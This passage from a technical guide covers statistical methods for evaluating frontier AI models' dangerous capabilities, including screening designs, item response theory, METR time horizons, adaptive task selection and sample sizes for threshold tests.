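Some problems occur only in a particular combination of settings, for instance when one piece of agent software cannot handle one tool. To look for them, testers can use a *covering array*, a set of combinations that includes every pair of levels of any two factors at least once. The five factors have 40 such pairs, and six combinations cover them all. One combination has every factor at the high level. In the other five, the only high factors are A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E, or E and A. Six combinations are also enough for ten two-level factors, which have 1,024 possible combinations.

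A covering array is useful as a check before the main test, but its six results are too few to separate the effects of the factors. Recent experience suggests that evaluators need such a check. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, two kinds of agent software installed a different version of a programming tool from the one the grader used. This crashed the grader in 13 trials, which counted as failures.

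In Starace's experiment, a technical fault broke about a fifth of the runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the harder tasks with either of the two more elaborate agent programs. The difference between the best and worst agent programs was 14 points when the broken runs were counted as failures and 28 points when they were excluded. A single run per combination would probably have missed this fault. An evaluator needs about a dozen runs of the affected combination for a 90% chance of seeing a fault that breaks one run in five.

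### Screening, then a second stage

The evaluator does not know in advance which factors matter, so spending the whole budget on one large design would be wasteful. DOT&E recommends starting with a *screening experiment*, a small test to find the factors with the largest effects. Testers can then study those factors in more detail. *TCARD* (2026) takes the same approach to choosing a prompt. It screened possible prompt components with a budget of 21 evaluations and limited how many could be active at once, because too many instructions tend to confuse models.

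The half fraction works well as a first stage. If one of the five factors has no effect, the 16 combinations form a full factorial design for the other four. If two have no effect, each of the eight combinations of the remaining three has 20 runs. In the second stage, the evaluator can run the 16 combinations left out of the first, which removes the confounding, or concentrate on the few most promising combinations.

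Evaluators should not drop a factor just because its effect is not statistically significant. If a factor adds 10 points, the 160-run test gives a significant result only 35% of the time, but the better level comes out ahead 94% of the time. An evaluator who wants the highest success rate can therefore keep the level that did better. If the factor has no effect, either level gives the same success rate, though one may cost more.

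The first stage also needs repeated runs. With only one result per combination, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, and overestimated it about sixfold. As a result, the effect of one useful change at first looked like chance. This is a smaller problem for independent pass-or-fail runs, because their variance can be calculated from the success rate.

Some combinations may be impossible, for example because a program does not support a tool. Software can then choose the best set of feasible combinations, called an *optimal design*. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)*, report growing interest in these designs. With pass-or-fail results, however, the best set depends on the success rates the test is meant to measure, so an evaluator without a good earlier version to go by has to guess those rates.

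### The best condition and its inflated score

Defence testers usually want to know how a system performs across all the conditions it will meet. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities often wants to know how the model performs in the condition where it does best, because someone determined to misuse it would look for that condition too. In the example with tools and token budget, that evaluator would focus on the 35% rate for the best combination rather than the 20% average over all four.

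Picking the best of many noisy results inflates the score. Suppose none of the five factors matters and the model's true success rate is 10% in all 16 combinations. With ten runs per combination, the best one would score 29% on average, and it would reach at least 20% in more than 99% of such tests. The developer would almost always impose safeguards that its rule does not require. If the true rate were 20% everywhere, the best combination would score 44% on average.

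The evaluator can reduce this bias by using all 160 runs to estimate the five main effects, then setting each factor to its better level and adding up the effects to predict the rate for that combination. If the true rate is 20% everywhere, the predicted rate is about 33%, which is lower than 44% but still far too high.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of agent software, using a small Llama model on questions that require several pieces of information. The best combination, which used only the tool component, scored 0.284 on a scale from 0 to 1 in this first sweep but averaged 0.233 over ten repeats. Picking the top scorer probably explains only part of the drop, because five other combinations also scored lower in the repeats, which suggests that the first sample of questions was easy.

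The evaluator should therefore rerun the winning condition on fresh items and base the decision only on the new results. With 100 fresh items, the rule from the running example applies again, and the developer may skip the stricter safeguards if the model solves 13 or fewer. The items have to be new because settings can fit quirks of the old ones. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, warn that developers who keep improving an agent on a fixed benchmark may adjust its prompts, tools and time limits to that benchmark. The fresh result is an unbiased estimate of the model's solve rate under the chosen condition, but the rate may be higher under another condition.

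A larger sample does not make up for weak elicitation. If the evaluator in the example tests the model on 1,000 items without the better tools and the larger budget, the 95% interval will run from about 13% to 17%. That interval is narrow, but it excludes 35%, the model's rate with both, which is what the developer needs to know. Nadgir and colleagues observed a larger gap on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the 39 tasks with agent software called CORE-Agent (95% interval 36% to 66%) and 94.9% with OpenAI's own Codex software at the same reasoning setting.

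### How much agent software and prompts change scores

Other measured differences range from almost nothing to nearly as large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in one programming benchmark with standard agent software and 55.4% with Anthropic's own software, Claude Code. But METR (2026) found no clear advantage for developers' own software when it measured time horizons. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of resampled datasets, which is nearly a tie. Quadrupling the token budget to 32 million barely changed the result.

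Many of the reported differences come from single runs, which makes them hard to interpret. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the agent software moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points. But the test had only 15 tasks, and for another model, repeating one condition unchanged moved the score by 13 points.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models with three kinds of agent software and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest programming tasks, swapping the software changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same software. On a larger set of tasks, Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, averaged over four models.

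Some pairs of model and software were exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it did not continue answers that had reached the length limit. Dan and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which the choice of software changed scores by 0.9 and 1.7 points for two models and by 7.5 points for a third.

These results suggest that well-made agent software often performs about equally well on programming tasks, but an evaluator cannot assume this for a new model, even a stronger one. On the harder tasks, Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models tested, gained the most from elaborate software. This contradicted Starace's prediction, made before the test, that a stronger model would be less sensitive to the choice of software.

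Evidence on prompts is also mixed. *PILAPS* (2026) compared three prompting methods on eight models in a test of implied meaning and found no overall effect on accuracy, though some models may have gained while others lost. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts optimised for one model and given to another improved the average result in 31 of 49 pairs and worsened it in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) ran a similar experiment with 11 models on a reasoning test and found that prompts optimised for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average.

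### Settings tuned on a predecessor

Those prompt studies moved settings between models in general. Moving them from a model to its direct successor is more relevant to an evaluator, but there is less evidence about it. Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 45 hard tasks with three kinds of agent software. OpenCode scored lowest, solving 19 tasks against 21 to 23 for the others. With the model's replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored highest in both of its runs, with 27 tasks against 20 to 24. The first difference is small enough to be chance, but an evaluator who had chosen the software on the old model would have missed the best option for the new one.

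Nadgir and colleagues report a similar reversal. Opus 4.5 scored highest with Claude Code (89.7%), while Opus 4.6 scored highest with CORE-Agent (100%). The two programs used different reasoning settings, so the reversal may be partly due to those settings.

Anthropic has explained that such settings go out of date because each component of agent software depends on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that assumption may stop being true. For example, its engineers built agent software for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too early when it believed it was nearing its context limit, so they regularly started a fresh session with a summary of the work so far. Opus 4.5 largely lacked the problem, so they dropped the restarts. With Opus 4.6, they also stopped dividing the work into short stages.

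An addition can also help only when the model is strong enough. In Liu's first sweep, asking a Llama model to review its own work lowered the score by 0.072 for the 8-billion-parameter version and raised it by 0.072 for the 70-billion-parameter version, though Liu ran the larger model only once.

Old settings sometimes carry over to a new model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) used a prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The prompt worked well, and neither automatic nor manual adaptation clearly improved on it.

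An evaluator can therefore treat the predecessor's best settings as one level of a factor and a simpler alternative as the other, as in the table for agent software. If the old settings still work, the results will show it without extra tests.

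## Choosing the tasks with the help of earlier results

Once the evaluator knows how to run the model, they choose which tasks to give it. If they reuse tasks that suited the predecessor, a much stronger model may solve nearly all of them. Testers call such a test *saturated*.

Suppose a new model solves 99 of 100 tasks. The evaluator knows its success rate on such tasks quite precisely, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 94.6% to 99.97%. But the evaluator has only a vague idea of the model's ability, because on the log-odds scale, where equal steps correspond to equal gains in ability, the interval runs from 2.9 to 8.3. If the model had solved 50 of 100 harder tasks, the interval would run from −0.4 to 0.4, which is less than a sixth as wide. If a model solves all 100 tasks, the evaluator cannot put any upper limit on its ability.

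If the developer's rule covers only tasks like these, saturation does no harm, because 99% is clearly above the 20% threshold. Saturation is a problem when the evaluator wants to estimate how the model would do on harder tasks or needs a baseline for forecasting its successor's performance.

### The information in one task

*Item response theory*, which statisticians developed for educational tests, measures how much an evaluator can learn from each task. Its two-parameter model uses the same S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but applies it to single items. The probability that a model with ability θ solves an item is

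*p* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a model solves the item half the time. The slope *a*, also called the discrimination, is large if a slightly stronger model does much better on the item, and small if success depends mostly on something other than ability, such as luck with an ambiguous instruction.

Write *y* = 1 for a success and *y* = 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood of the result is *y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*), and its derivative with respect to θ is *a*(*y* − *p*). The variance of this derivative is the *Fisher information*, a measure of how precisely one result locates θ:

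*I*(θ) = *a*²*p*(1 − *p*)

The information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. For a given slope, an item is most informative when the model solves it half the time.

| How often the model solves the item | Information, relative to an item solved half the time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% |
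| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |

An evaluator therefore needs about five items that the model solves 95% of the time to learn as much as from one that it solves half the time. The same holds for items that are too hard, because *p*(1 − *p*) is the same at a 5% success rate as at 95%.

Sometimes the evaluator wants to know the slope of a model's success curve as well as its position, for example to predict the success rate on easier and harder tasks. Items at the 50% point locate the curve but provide no information about its slope. Very easy and very hard items would show the slope best if their results were not so predictable. The best compromise uses two difficulties, placed symmetrically at log-odds of +*c* and −*c*, with half the runs at each. The information about position is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), and the information about slope to *c*²*p*(1 − *p*). Their product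 is largest when

*c* · tanh(*c*/2) = 1

which gives *c* = 1.54. The evaluator should therefore use tasks that the model solves 82.4% and 17.6% of the time. But finding such tasks requires knowing the curve that the test is supposed to measure.

Testers usually fill this gap with the predecessor's curve. Suppose they choose tasks that the predecessor solved 17.6% and 82.4% of the time, and the new model is 3 log-odds units stronger, about the difference between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in the Firefox test. The new model will solve 81% of the harder group and 99% of the easier one. The testers will then need about 3.6 times as many runs to estimate the curve as precisely as they could with well-placed tasks.

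### A wide first stage

The remedy is to test in two stages. The evaluator first runs a few tasks across a wide range of difficulty to estimate the model's level, then concentrates on tasks near that level.

If the slope is 1 and the difficulties are evenly spaced at a distance *d*, the total information is close to 1/*d* for any model well inside the range. With 25 tasks spread over 12 units of log-odds, from 4 below the predecessor's level to 8 above it, the spacing is about 0.5 and the information about 2, so the standard error is 0.7. That is precise enough for choosing the next tasks but not for a final result. The table compares three ways of using 100 tasks.

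| Plan | Standard error, no gain | Standard error, gain of 3 | Standard error, gain of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tasks at the predecessor's level | 0.20 | 0.47 | 1.23 |
| All 100 spread over the whole range | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 25 spread, then 75 at the level found | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The two-stage plan makes the test slightly less precise if the new model is no stronger than the old one, but it keeps the test usable if the new model is much stronger.

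In the running example, the tasks chosen in the second stage are no longer a random sample from the class. The model will solve about half of them however strong it is, because the evaluator chose tasks near its level. To estimate the model's success rate on the class, the evaluator has to estimate θ first, then compute σ(*a*(θ − *b*)) for each task in the class, or in a random sample of it, and average the results. The accuracy of that average depends on how well the curve fits and how accurate the task difficulties are.

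Estimates of task difficulty usually come from earlier models' results, which can be a problem for the tasks needed to test a stronger model. If no earlier model has solved a task, the evaluator knows that it is hard but not how hard. It could be slightly too hard for those models, or it could be impossible because of a mistake in the instructions. To rank such tasks, an evaluator needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on AI results.

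### METR's time horizon

The best-known such measure is the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR uses it to compute the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks in the version used for most of 2026, it had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

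The model under test then attempts each task about six times. METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

*p* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the item response model with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, except that the steepness varies by AI model rather than by task. Once METR has *h* and β, it can compute the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, the horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than *h*.

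Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as several levels of one puzzle. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so that a large family does not dominate. To get a confidence interval, it redraws families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refits the curve each time.

The curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, but they aren't. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third every time and failed another third every time. Repeating the tasks in these two groups adds little information, so the evaluator would learn more from new tasks of the same length.

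The time a task takes humans also tracks its difficulty for AI unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, letting each task have its own difficulty and estimating how average difficulty depends on human time. Average difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. A model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The estimated curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's method. An evaluator who uses human time to choose first-stage tasks across a range of difficulty should therefore not count tasks of 2, 10 and 30 minutes as three levels.

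### What longer tasks changed

By late 2025, METR had too few long tasks for the strongest models. Of its 170 tasks, 14 took people eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR released a larger set of 228 tasks, including 31 of that length, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows four of these models, with horizons in minutes. The last column is the upper end of each 95% interval divided by the lower end.

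| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Upper end ÷ lower end, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | 11.5 → 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | 4.1 → 4.1 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | 3.4 → 2.7 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | 4.0 → 4.7 |

The interval shrank most for Opus 4.5, the strongest model. It widened slightly for GPT-4, which had no chance of solving the long tasks. Item response theory predicts this, since long tasks are informative only about models that sometimes solve them and sometimes fail.

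The estimates also changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two figures are based on slightly different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. An evaluator who adds harder tasks for a new model should therefore run the predecessor on them too, or part of the measured gain may come from the change in tasks. METR could not do this for all the older models, because developers had withdrawn some of them.

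The larger set was adequate only briefly. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's tasks were too short for the two-point design. For Opus 4.6, even the steepest curve that METR tried by adjusting its results has a 50% horizon of 9 hours and an 80% horizon of just over 2 hours. On that curve, the model's success rate falls to 17.6% only for tasks that take people more than 40 hours. METR had no task longer than 30 hours, so it had to infer the half of the curve for longer tasks largely from the half for shorter ones.

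### How much the curve matters

When the data cover only part of the curve, the result depends heavily on assumptions about the curve's shape. In March 2026, METR removed a penalty on steep slopes that its fitting program had included by mistake. The penalty had made all the curves too shallow, and removing it reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then checked how much other reasonable choices would change the estimates.

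| Change in the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correction for errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models, possibly 0–60% |

When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had strictly improved. Under a logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail a two-minute task. Fitting even a few such failures requires a shallow curve, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve can be steeper. The 80% horizon, which lies closer to the short tasks, almost doubled.

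The effect of leaving out public tasks came mainly from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 had improved greatly. Developers could in principle train on public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not. METR considers the high scores legitimate and thinks they show how much a few tasks can change the result.

Errors in human times probably inflate the longest times most, because the largest of many noisy values are usually too large. METR found that 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates made without an attempt were within a factor of 4. In January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

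In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a later reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in human times, which widened the confidence intervals for time horizons by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. But if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual testers differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. An evaluator can therefore rely on the trend more than on the horizon of any one model.

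METR found that it predicted results on held-out task families best when it used one slope for all AI models. Estimating a separate slope for each model added noise that outweighed the benefit. Sharing a slope is one useful way to rely on earlier models, because a new model's own slope is hard to estimate when it solves nearly every task. But the evaluator then has to assume that the new model's success rate falls with difficulty in the same way as its predecessors' did.

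The selection of tasks matters more than any of these choices. METR says the uncertainty from task selection, which its intervals already include, is often a factor of two in either direction.

### Very high reliability

Some decisions depend on whether a model succeeds nearly always, for example when failures are damaging or hard to notice. The 50% horizon doesn't show this, and estimates of the 80% horizon depend on details of the method. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that gives each task its own difficulty, estimated 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task. The second figure is much lower because a few unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. A statistician who works with METR replied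 that his similar model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that the reanalysis had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty.

Such data are not enough to estimate a 99% horizon. A researcher at METR estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. A model with a true success rate of 99% would fail about 3 of those 300, and the 95% interval for its success rate would still run from 97.1% to 99.8%. The tasks have to be diverse because 300 variants of one problem could miss the unusual kind of task on which the model fails.

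The answer key also has to be almost free of errors. If 2% of the tasks are broken, even a perfect model scores 98%, and its 99% horizon comes out as zero. Choosing better difficulties doesn't avoid this, because any test of 99% reliability consists of tasks the model almost always solves.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, replaced METR's saturated test with one that includes much harder tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, whereas METR's old measurements were unreliable above 16 hours. The length of task that models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the best model in about seven months will finish tasks four times as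 long as today's best model can, so the evaluator should include some tasks that no current model can solve.

METR also added tasks that require judgement and whose answers a program cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models design a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers rate the result. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, so a pass-or-fail score for usefulness would have been zero. But their ratings rose from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5. Ratings with several levels are informative over a wider range of ability than a single pass mark, though they depend on human graders and cost more per result.

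### Factorized Active Querying

Item response models help the evaluator choose tasks, but the final estimate depends on the item response model being right. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) presents a method, Factorized Active Querying, that uses old results to choose tasks but keeps the estimate unbiased even when those results are a poor guide to the new model. The method is for an evaluator who has a large fixed bank of tasks and can run only some of them. It estimates the share of the whole bank that the new model would solve.

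The method starts with a table of old results that has one row for each earlier model and one column for each task, and may have many gaps. From this table, a program learns a short list of numbers *u* for each model and another list *v* for each task. It predicts that the model solves the task with probability σ(*u* · *v*), where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products. We can think of the entries of *u* as the model's skills, such as coding or reasoning, and those of *v* as how much the task depends on each skill. Using several skills instead of a single ability lets the program represent a model that is strong in mathematics but weak at following instructions.

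The new model has no results yet, so its skills start at the average of the earlier models, with a spread taken from the differences between them. The program then repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. It predicts the new model's chance *p̂*ⱼ of solving each task *j*.
2. It gives each task a probability *q*ⱼ of being next, and draws one task at random.
3. The new model attempts the task.
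4. The program records the result and updates its estimate of the model's skills.

If the predictions were exactly right, step 2 would work best with *q*ⱼ proportional to √(*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)). This favours tasks whose outcome is uncertain, as item response theory does. Early on, the program also favours tasks that would reveal the most about the new model's skills. By default, it divides 5% of the probability equally among all tasks, so that every task always has some chance of being chosen.

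The raw share of successes would be biased, because some tasks are more likely to come up than others. The program therefore computes a separate estimate of the accuracy from each attempt and averages these at the end. If the bank has *N* tasks and the program drew task *j* with result *z*ⱼ (1 or 0), the estimate from that attempt is

average of all *p̂* + (*z*ⱼ − *p̂*ⱼ)/(*N* · *q*ⱼ)

The first part is the average prediction over the whole bank. The second part corrects it using the difference between the new result and its prediction, with more weight for tasks that are less likely to be selected. On average over the random draw, the correction equals the sum over all tasks of *q*ⱼ × (*z*ⱼ − *p̂*ⱼ)/(*N* · *q*ⱼ). The probabilities *q*ⱼ cancel, which leaves the true accuracy minus the average prediction. Adding the average prediction gives exactly the true accuracy, however bad the predictions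 were. The proof requires only that the program fixes its predictions and probabilities before it receives the result, and that every task has some chance of selection.

This cancellation does not apply to the spread of the estimates, so poor predictions widen the interval. The interval also relies on a normal approximation, which is accurate for large budgets, and assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance. An evaluator who wants to stop as soon as the result is clear needs a confidence sequence, which can also use old results.

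### How well it worked

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, with results on about 21,600 questions. They sorted the models by release date, used the older 2,200 as history and evaluated each of the newer 2,200 as if it had just come out. This is a fairer test than a random split, in which the program could learn from models newer than the one under test.

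They measured the gain by the *effective sample size*, the number of randomly chosen questions that would give the same precision. With a complete history, it was four to five times the number of questions they asked. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 questions in many subjects, 1,500 questions gave the same precision as 7,515 random ones. The effective sample size was 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the best of several simpler methods. The researchers picked this best method after seeing the results, to give the simpler methods an advantage.

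The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets. Coverage stayed stable across release dates, from models released just after the cut-off to the newest ones.

The gains depend on having results for the same questions. The researchers also applied the method to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as if no earlier model had attempted it, and estimated each question's properties from MMLU-Pro questions with similar wording. The gain over random sampling was at most 1.32 times. Without any history or other useful information, the method cannot be expected to beat random sampling.

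Evaluators of dangerous abilities will usually be closer to this second case. Few have results from 2,200 earlier models on the same tasks, and many have results from fewer than ten. When Wu and colleagues hid all but 0.1% of the old results, they kept about as many as two models would produce by answering every question. With so few results, the method had only a modest advantage over the simpler ones, and it had none at the two largest budgets.

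### What a large jump costs

The newer leaderboard models differed from the older ones, but the experiment did not isolate models that had made a large jump. A calculation shows what to expect after such a jump. Suppose the bank in the running example has 1,000 tasks. From earlier results, the program predicts a 2% success rate on 800 hard tasks and 42% on the other 200, or 10% overall. The new model's log-odds of success are 3 higher than predicted on every task, so it solves 29% of the hard tasks and 94% of the others, or 42% overall. The table leaves out the 5% reserve and the early exploration.

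| Situation | Variance per run, random sampling | Variance per run, guided sampling | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump, predictions correct | 0.090 | 0.044 | 2.0 times |
| Jump, predictions not updated | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.9 times |
| Jump, predictions fully updated | 0.244 | 0.170 | 1.4 times |

The estimate is centred on 42% in both cases with a jump, although the program initially predicted 10%. With outdated predictions, guided sampling is slightly less efficient than unguided sampling. The program recovers part of the benefit of guidance as it adjusts its predictions to the new model's strength. A large jump therefore reduces efficiency, but the estimate remains valid.

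Recovery is easy in this example because the model improved equally on all tasks. If a model has instead gained a skill that all earlier models lacked, the old table contains no pattern that separates the tasks the model can now solve from those it still cannot. The program does not revise its description of the tasks during the test, so it may keep predicting failure on many tasks that the model would solve.

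Small tests need more caution. With a 5% reserve, *q*ⱼ can be as low as 0.05/*N*, so one unexpected success can add up to 20 to the sum that the program averages. In a test of 240 runs, about the smallest that Wu and colleagues tried, adding 20 would move the estimate by 8 percentage points. The estimate is still unbiased, but the normal approximation may be poor and the interval misleading. An evaluator who expects a jump can raise the reserve to 50%, which limits the effect of one such result to less than 1 point but gives up some of the gain if no jump occurs.

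The guarantee also covers only the tasks in the bank. If the 1,000 tasks are a random sample from a larger class and the true rate is near 20%, the estimated rate for the class still has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points even after the model has attempted every task in the bank.

If the new model solves 98% of the bank, the method will estimate that rate correctly, but the evaluator will learn little about the model's ability and will have to add harder tasks. No earlier model has attempted those tasks, so the old results are least useful for choosing among them.

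## Setting the sample size without a past variance

After choosing the conditions and tasks, the evaluator has to decide how many items to use and how many times to run each one. The variance of a pass-or-fail result cannot exceed 0.25, so the required sample size depends far less on the missing past variance than on the distance between the new model's success rate and the threshold.

### Accuracy on these tasks or on all tasks of their kind

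The right sample size depends on whether you want to estimate the success rate on the items in the test or on all items of their kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*.

The share of successful runs estimates both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but with different uncertainty. For benchmark accuracy, the only error comes from the model possibly solving an item on one run and failing it on the next, and enough repeated runs make this error negligible. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) give a Bayesian formula for this case in *Don't Pass@k* and use it to rank 11 models on mathematics competitions with up to 80 runs per question. The estimate of generalized accuracy has a further error because a different sample of items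 might have been easier or harder, and repeated runs of the same items do not reduce this error.

Many evaluators use the same formula for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, dividing the standard deviation of the results by √*n*. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark while the evidence is too weak to show a difference on similar tasks. The developer's rule in the running example is about a class of tasks, so the evaluator needs generalized accuracy and the wider interval.

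Keller and colleagues also analysed the results with a *generalized linear mixed model*, a standard tool in other fields that AI evaluators rarely use. In its simplest form, the log-odds that a model solves item *j* are

θ + *u*ⱼ

where θ is the model's ability and *u*ⱼ is the easiness of the item. The items' values of *u* are assumed to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, which a program estimates from the data. This is an item response model with equal slopes, except that it treats the items as a random sample. To get generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages the success rate over the whole distribution of *u*. The average can be far from the rate on a typical item. If θ is −2 and τ is 2, the model solves an item of average difficulty 12% of the time, but its generalized accuracy is about 22%, because it does very well on the easiest items.

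The study tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). For generalized accuracy, the mixed model gave estimates similar to the plain averages, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on the mixed model's assumptions about how difficulty varies, which the evaluator can partly check against the data.

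The mixed model also separates variation between items from variation across repeated runs on the same item. Some of the models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, their results on each question were more consistent, but their success varied more from question to question. An evaluator seeking a more precise estimate would gain more from adding new questions on the table task and from repeating runs on the fallacy task.

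### Who has to prove what

In the running example, the evaluator assumes that the model's success rate is at least 20% until the results show otherwise. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi set up the test the same way in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, arguing that failing to find a dangerous capability does not show that it is absent. They applied this standard to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings came from tests too small to support the accompanying policy claims.

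This choice can determine whether the stricter safeguards apply. In the 100-item test, the developer may skip them after 13 successes or fewer. If the evaluator instead had to prove that the model is above the threshold, with the same 5% type I error rate, the safeguards would apply only after 28 successes or more. The two rules lead to opposite decisions for 14 to 27 successes. With 1,000 items, they disagree only for success rates between about 18% and 22%.

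A developer that bears the burden of proof cannot gain by making the test smaller, because with fewer than 14 items it could not clear even a model that failed every item.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, since replaced, put the burden of proof on the company, which could keep its weaker safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that some models had clearly approached a threshold but it could not tell whether they had passed it. It applied the stricter safeguards to these models as a precaution. It added that this uncertainty made it harder to convince others that they should act too.

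Evaluators should settle both the threshold and the burden of proof before they see any results. Otherwise, if a model scored 20 out of 100, each side would be tempted to argue for the rule that favours it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on capability thresholds in the design phase for this reason. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a similar order for certifying AI systems, in which a regulator first sets an acceptable failure rate, a value judgement like setting a speed limit. The system then passes only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate does not exceed the acceptable rate.

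### From error rates to a number of items

If the evaluator only wants an estimate with a given margin of error, the formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *d* is half the width of the 95% interval. The variance *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 0.5, so 385 items are enough for ±5 percentage points whatever the model's success rate. If the evaluator knew that the rate was about 20%, 246 items would do. Not knowing the variance therefore adds about half to the cost.

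A test against a threshold needs a different formula. Write *p*₀ for the threshold and *p*₁ for the success rate at which the evaluator wants to be fairly sure of clearing the model. Then

*n* = (*z*_α √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*_β √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))²/(*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

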